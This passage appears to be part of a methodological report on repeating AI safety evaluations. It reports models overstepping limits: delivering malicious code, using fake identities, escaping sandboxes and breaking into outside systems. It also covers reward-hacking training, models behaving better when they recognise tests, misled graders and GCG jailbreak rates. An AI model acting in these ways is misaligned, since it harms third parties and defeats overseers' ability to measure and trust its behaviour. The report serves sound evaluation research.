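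Mythos 5 ran each scenario five times. If the runs were effectively independent, the 95 percent margin on its rate would be about 4 points either way. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 500 runs would give only as much information as 100 independent runs, and the margin would be about 10 points. The right margin for similar new scenarios lies between these two. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 produced no attacks, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 3 percent of similar scenarios reliably producing one.

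Neither model attacked in this test, but they seem to have held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5's written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore be more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack in a setting with fewer obstacles. Testers can check this by making the attack easier.

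Anthropic built its own reconstruction, in which hacking exercises could not be solved within the permitted limits. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived someone or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82 percent of runs (95 percent interval 75 to 87), compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 (24 to 39) and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 (26 to 41). Anthropic reports results from 150 runs, and these intervals assume 150 independent runs per model. If runs shared scenarios, the intervals would be wider, but probably not by enough to close the gap of about 50 points between Mythos 5 and the two newer models. The difference between the newer models could easily be chance.

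Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. The auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In the formula for a customer's overall rate, Anthropic has estimated r_s for an unusually provocative setting but doesn't know w_s, the share of real tasks that resemble it.

A comparison of the two groups' results supports the warning.

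| Model | Delivered malicious code (AISI) | Severe harm in hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to escape a sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5's rate was about 30 times as high in Anthropic's hacking exercise as in AISI's, partly because the definitions differed. For example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of AISI's runs, which would have counted as severe harm under Anthropic's rule, but it delivered malicious code in only 8 percent. It also filled its memory before reaching the turn limit in 153 of AISI's 200 runs, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

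The finding that Mythos 5 behaved worst of these four models is much more robust than any of the rates, because it held across different teams, scenarios and definitions. The last column comes from programming and data tasks that the models could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain them. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did even worse than Mythos 5 on these tasks, at 70 percent. The agreement among the three tests is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be, because all three used related versions of Petri. Two of them also recreated situations in which Mythos 5 had already misbehaved, which tends to make it look worse than models with different weaknesses.

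Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38 percent of runs. That version served as a positive control, which AISI's sabotage study lacked. It showed that the test could detect a model disposed to carry out the attack, which makes the released models' results more informative than they would be without a control.

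### An error that repeats perfectly

Evaluation awareness can undermine all of these results. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score describes how it behaves under observation. Let a be the chance that it recognizes the situation as a test, g its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and u its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is

ag + (1 − a)u

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test (g = 0) but misbehaves 20 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 95 percent of test runs, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1 percent. In ordinary use, where the model might suspect a test 1 percent of the time, the rate would be 19.8 percent. Exact re-execution and statistical replication won't reveal this gap, because another 20,000 runs or a second laboratory using the same scenarios will also find a rate of about 1 percent. Varying the scenarios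 won't reveal it either if they all look like tests.

Souly and colleagues found that, across the sabotage scenarios, models sometimes said they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on did so in 36.3 percent of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. These figures are averages over all the attempts in a scenario, which matters because the auditor could retry when a model became suspicious. For example, if a model suspects a test in 30 percent of attempts and the auditor restarts up to twice whenever it does, the model will have been suspicious at some point in 30 percent of scenarios but in only 2.7 percent of final attempts.

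A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of recognition during the task is probably between the two.

Even in a realistic simulation, the task itself can reveal that the model is being tested. Souly and colleagues took tasks from their staff's real use of Claude Code and repeated them in their simulator. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, the best was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same models easily picked out the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this is harmless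 if the model would meet the same tasks in real use, because it would be equally suspicious there. But testers often study dangerous situations because they hope users will rarely encounter them.

Minor details can act as cues too. *Propensity Inference* varied the label that models put around their reasoning, and one label common in published alignment tests slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models. Testers can avoid that label only because someone noticed its effect.

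When a model recognizes an alignment test, its measured rate of misbehavior tends to be too low, but when it recognizes a simulation, the rate can be too high. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Whenever Mythos 5 caused severe harm in Anthropic's reconstruction, it had treated in its reasoning either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

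Testers still shouldn't dismiss such runs, because a model disposed to attack whatever seems simulated is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes reality for a simulation. In the real incidents, models attacked real organizations while insisting that these targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed this belief in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use.

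### Better training or better recognition

Anthropic's newer models scored much better than Mythos 5 in both groups' tests. They may have learned to respect limits or become better at recognizing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training.

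Some of Anthropic's evidence favours training as the explanation for the models' better behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to cause severe harm even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. In Anthropic's replays of the real incidents, Mythos 5.1 declined to go ahead about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The recorded outputs in those replays came from real systems, so clumsy simulation is a less likely explanation for its good behaviour. Mythos 5.1 may still have recognised the replays as tests, because a model can suspect an alignment test from the situation alone.

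Several experiments could separate the two explanations more directly.

- Testers could tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test. If its attack rate fell to the newer models' level, recognition alone would be enough to explain the gap.
- They could remove the cues that newer models mention. A rate that rises as recognition falls would count against better training, provided the changes didn't also make the attack easier or more tempting.
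- With access to the weights, they could suppress the internal activity that accompanies recognition. They would need to suppress unrelated activity as a control, since any interference might disrupt the model's behaviour.
- Developers could compare test results with records of real use, in situations as similar as possible. This is the most relevant comparison, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare to measure.

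Simply comparing a model's runs in which it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't is less reliable. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the ones that most tempt the model to misbehave, so the two groups of runs would differ in more than whether the model recognized the test.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Even if training caused the improvement, it may have changed the model's behaviour only in situations like the training examples. The file-server developer had this problem when retraining protected a folder called "backups" but not the same folder when it was named "archive". Training on cases that resemble a test can likewise raise the test score without changing behaviour in other situations. To support a claim about a disposition, a developer needs separate audits whose scenarios differ from the training cases in subject, wording and kind of temptation.

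Anthropic has some evidence of wider improvement. It wrote 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning, in which a model explains away obstacles to its task, and ran each five times per model. A grader scored the runs from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely during training, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from training the model to do well on this test.

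Anthropic built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so comparing models on them is a mild form of circular analysis and could favour newer models that fail in different situations. The decline during Opus 5's training is harder to explain this way, but the model could have been learning to recognize tests over the same period.

Behaviour in training did not predict the test scores well either. Milder biased reasoning appeared in about 2.5 to 2.7 percent of Opus 5's episodes throughout training, while its average score on the 12 scenarios fell by more than half, an improvement that the training records alone would not have shown.

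Mythos 5's biased-reasoning score also improved when Anthropic retrained it with extra exercises in respecting limits. Measuring evaluation awareness in both versions would show whether the exercises had also taught the model to recognize tests.

Harmful training can also carry over to other behaviour. The version of Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face had learned to exploit flawed scoring, and it then stole credentials and broke into an outside service. Developers therefore can't assume that a change in training affects only the behaviour they meant it to, and a separate audit has to look for new faults as well as the old one.

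Anthropic now includes its reconstructed scenarios in the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. If it trains models on similar cases, good scores on those scenarios will be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. It can preserve some of the tests' value by keeping some scenarios out of training and asking people who haven't seen the training cases to write new ones.

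## Having someone else repeat the test

Outsiders can write new scenarios for a developer, and they can also repeat the whole investigation, which tends to expose choices that the first team didn't write down. They also have less reason to prefer a particular result. Preparing for them can help too, since Anthropic noticed its missing set of transcripts only while gathering records for METR.

A second team that copies the first team's materials can copy its mistakes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives an example from AISI's July 2026 test. Some of the tasks contained a configuration error, and their instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack through the prohibited network. Another laboratory using the same task files would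 probably find a similar rate and could overlook the error just as easily.

### How much a second team adds

Suppose a careful team would report a finding 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes's rule, the team's report multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If a second team with the same error rates reports the same finding, and its errors are independent of the first team's, its report multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, for a combined factor of about 20.

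If the teams share a simulator or a grader, a fault that misled the first may well mislead the second. Let r be the probability that the second team reports a false finding when the first team already has. If the second team would still report a true finding 90 percent of the time, its report multiplies the odds by

0.9 / r

If the errors are independent, r is 0.2. If r is 0.6, the second report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and if r is 0.9, it leaves the odds unchanged.

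Nobody can measure r for a single investigation, but a reader can judge it roughly by checking, for each thing the teams shared, whether a fault in it would produce the result they agree on. For example, a grader that misses half of all attacks could make both teams underestimate a model's attack rate, but it could not make them both report attacks that never happened.

| What both teams use | Mistake they could share | How the second team can avoid it |
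|---|---|---|
| Task files | A faulty task provokes the behaviour | Write new tasks from the claim, not from the old files |
| Transcripts | The record is incomplete or false | Compare it with logs from another machine or with outside records |
| Simulator | Unrealistic replies change what the model does | Build a different simulator, or replay recorded outputs |
| Grader | The same runs get the wrong label | Have people label a sample without seeing the earlier labels |
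| Scaffold | The software drops an instruction or cuts runs short | Use another scaffold, and read the exact input the model received |
| Access terms | The developer withholds the same evidence from both | Choose what to examine, and publish the terms |
| The first team's explanation | The second team looks for what the first one found | Write down conclusions before reading the first report |

### Two investigations of one incident

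AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the July incident on 23 October 2026. Anthropic calls AISI's report independent, and AISI (2026) writes that Anthropic performed its analysis independently. Each team ran its own experiments and wrote its own conclusions. But Järviniemi and colleagues, who wrote AISI's report, also say they worked closely with Anthropic, and that the two groups shared and discussed their findings. The organizations agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions.

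This sharing matters more for some of their agreements than for others. Both teams say that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. They relied on the same transcripts, which can be wrong. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined in that earlier investigation were spoofed. A second team that read the same files without checking them would have made the same mistakes. In AISI's incident, though, the main events also left evidence outside the transcripts. According to XenoSpectrum, an outside developer examined the submitted code and warned that it was malicious. The agreement about what the model did is therefore fairly reliable.

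The teams also agree that Mythos 5 misbehaved more than newer Claude models. Both used versions of Petri, and AISI's grader, Claude Opus 5, also judged its own runs. But grader bias is unlikely to explain the gap. If the grader had missed half of Opus 5's attacks in AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 5's true rate would be 2 percent instead of 1, still far below Mythos 5's 60 percent. A bias in favour of all Claude models would have lowered Mythos 5's measured rate too.

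The simulator is a bigger worry, since the newer models may have scored better only because they recognized the scenarios as tests. The ranking is reliable for simulations like this one, but agreement between the teams can't show that it holds in other settings.

The sharing most weakens the agreement about why Mythos 5 kept attacking. Anthropic had published its explanation, "biased reasoning", in September. Järviniemi and colleagues cite that work and reach a similar conclusion, which they call "motivated reasoning". They had new evidence, but they also knew Anthropic's explanation. Both teams relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit it is unclear how to verify either. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked detailed information about the training, so they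 could not check Anthropic's account on this point.

A team that had read neither report could test the explanation better. Anyone can try this for one of Anthropic's own incidents, because Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Only people with special access can see the unredacted record of AISI's incident.

METR is one of the few outside organizations with that access, and it has agreed to look at both sets of incidents. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate the company's four. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. For the July incident, AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR when AISI published its report on 23 October, so neither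 of that day's reports could draw on METR's conclusions.

METR's review will be most useful where it differs from the first two. METR has to start from the same transcripts, but it can have people grade the actions, build scenarios without Petri, and form its own explanation first. If it instead reruns the existing experiments with the existing grader, it will mainly learn whether the other teams reported their numbers correctly.

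### The same description, different code

Two teams can also get different results when neither has made a mistake, because a published description leaves many choices open. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* using GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model answer harmful requests. They ran it against one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and changed only details that competent researchers might set differently.

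| Change | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Message format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Message format from Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Meta's format, with the filter for impossible characters from a common GCG program | 78% |
| Meta's format, with unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Meta's format, with weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Two laboratories could both report running GCG against this model and get results that differ by 14 points, or by 38 if one of them left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). In another experiment on an older Llama model, mishandling a single invisible space reduced the attack's success by 28 percent.

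Small samples can hide such differences. Beyer and colleagues note that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some researchers test on as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42 to 58 percent. If it works on 20 of 40, the interval runs from about 35 to 65 percent, so two teams' results could agree within the margin of error even if their implementations differed a great deal.

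An outside team should ideally repeat a test twice, first by running the original code to check the published number, and then by writing its own code from the published description. If the first attempt agrees with the original and the second does not, the number probably depends on a choice that the description left out. A team that only runs the original code will not learn how much the number depends on such choices.

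In July 2025, nine members of the international network of government AI safety institutes held their third joint testing exercise, which covered agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its two parts. Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, some in languages other than English, and AISI led tests of hacking. The teams ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and were more interested in problems of method than in the scores. Joint testing is useful for finding undocumented choices, because several teams have to follow the same instructions. It is less useful for finding faulty tasks, because every team would take the same tasks from the benchmark.

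### Checking a grader against people

The grader is one of those choices. Beyer and colleagues complain that safety researchers use many different model graders, seldom check the graders' verdicts by hand, and ignore their biases towards particular models and attacks. Larsen's inconsistent grader and the Anthropic monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning show why such checks matter.

Checking a grader starts with people, who should label transcripts without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model. Two people should label the same sample separately, because they may not agree either. Their raw agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each of them flags 12 of 200 file-server runs, and they disagree about 12 runs. They agree 94 percent of the time, but only six runs have a flag from both. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance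 would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each person flagged 6 percent of runs at random, they would agree on 88.7 percent of runs (0.06² + 0.94²). Kappa is therefore only about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With labels this inconsistent, the two people should clarify their rule before they use it to judge the grader.

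The next problem is finding the cases the grader missed. In a random sample of 200 runs, perhaps 12 will contain the behaviour. If the grader caught nine of those, its detection rate could be from 47 to 91 percent. Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately makes better use of people's time.

Suppose a grader flags 600 of 10,000 runs. People read 200 of the flagged runs and find that 160 are real, then read 400 of the unflagged ones and find four that the grader missed. The estimated number of real cases is

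600 × 160/200 + 9,400 × 4/400 = 480 + 94 = 574

so the true rate is about 5.7 percent, and the grader catches about 84 percent of cases. The four misses account for most of the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the share of bad runs among the unflagged ones goes from 0.4 to 2.5 percent, so the grader's detection rate could be as low as 67 percent or as high as 93. A tester who reads only flagged runs will discover the false alarms but none of the misses.

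The same labels can show whether two graders make the same mistakes. If each independently misses 16 percent of real cases, both will miss about 2.6 percent of them. If both actually miss 10 percent, the graders share a weakness, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models from one developer might well have this problem. A grader also needs a new check for every new kind of model or scenario, because one that handles short answers well may fail on a long agent run.

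### What a report should contain

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs different information for each kind of repetition.

| Kind of repetition | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Exact re-execution | Hash of the weights; hardware, software and number format; batch shapes; input tokens, seeds and recorded tool outputs; whether a second run matched |
| Statistical replication | Model version and complete setting; number of scenarios and of runs for each; excluded runs; stopping rule; counts and intervals; the grader, its instructions and its error rates; the margin for agreement, set in advance |
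| Robustness | What the testers varied, over what range, and what they left alone; the rate in every setting; how many set-ups they tried before settling on these |
| Any repetition by outsiders | Tools and materials the teams shared; what each knew of the other's results; who chose the evidence; payment, vetoes and redactions |

Parts of this list appear in official documents. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions, which is close to the National Academies' definition. "Consistent" could mean the same bits or the same rate, so either exact re-execution or statistical replication seems to satisfy this definition. The Code also sets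 no margin for how much results may differ. Of the kinds listed, robustness is closest to what the Code calls external validity.

The code applies these demands to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, and generally calls for outside evaluators to test them too. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce that requirement.

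NIST published a public draft of its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, so it is most useful for statistical replication. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is narrower, and its first version covers tests of chemical and biological ability. Developers who follow it explain in their model reports what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The standard includes a three-page template.

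All three deal mainly with planned tests, so they offer little help to someone who wants to rerun an incident. Even if a developer follows one of them closely, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test, because a full description is of limited use without access to the model.

### Secrecy, hazardous details and retired models

Developers have good reasons to hold back some of this information. Full transcripts can reveal personal information, working attacks and trade secrets. Test questions lose their value once models train on them, and some biology questions are dangerous to publish.

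The usual compromise is to let a few outsiders see everything and to publish a redacted version. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. It also tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

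In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be most useful for evidence like this, but the redactions prevent one from examining it.

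Control over publication also matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never see vetoed reviews, so those published under such terms could look more favorable to the company than the full set. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they would have inherited any error in the evidence behind it.

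Newer terms for outside evaluators are better. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Such access helps evaluators find evidence that the developer didn't think to offer, but it doesn't make them fully independent, since people who work in a company's offices and on its hardware may come to share its assumptions.

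When the questions themselves are hazardous, testers can publish a few harmless examples and a cryptographic hash of the full set, and give the full set to a government institute. The institute can later use the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced the questions, though the hash can't show that they were good ones. Keeping questions private also limits what outsiders can check. Beyer and colleagues calculated that key results published by Guan and colleagues in 2024 would have been inconclusive on public prompts alone, so an outsider without the private ones could neither confirm nor refute them.

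Tests of retired models are harder to repeat. A developer can keep the weights and let a trusted institute run them on request. Every kind of repetition then remains possible, as long as someone also maintains the software. If the developer won't do this, testers should collect as many runs as they can before the model is withdrawn, including continuations from the important points in any incident. Later researchers could regrade those transcripts with better graders or check the original counts, but they could not try a new prompt, so any doubt about robustness left when the model was withdrawn would stay unresolved.
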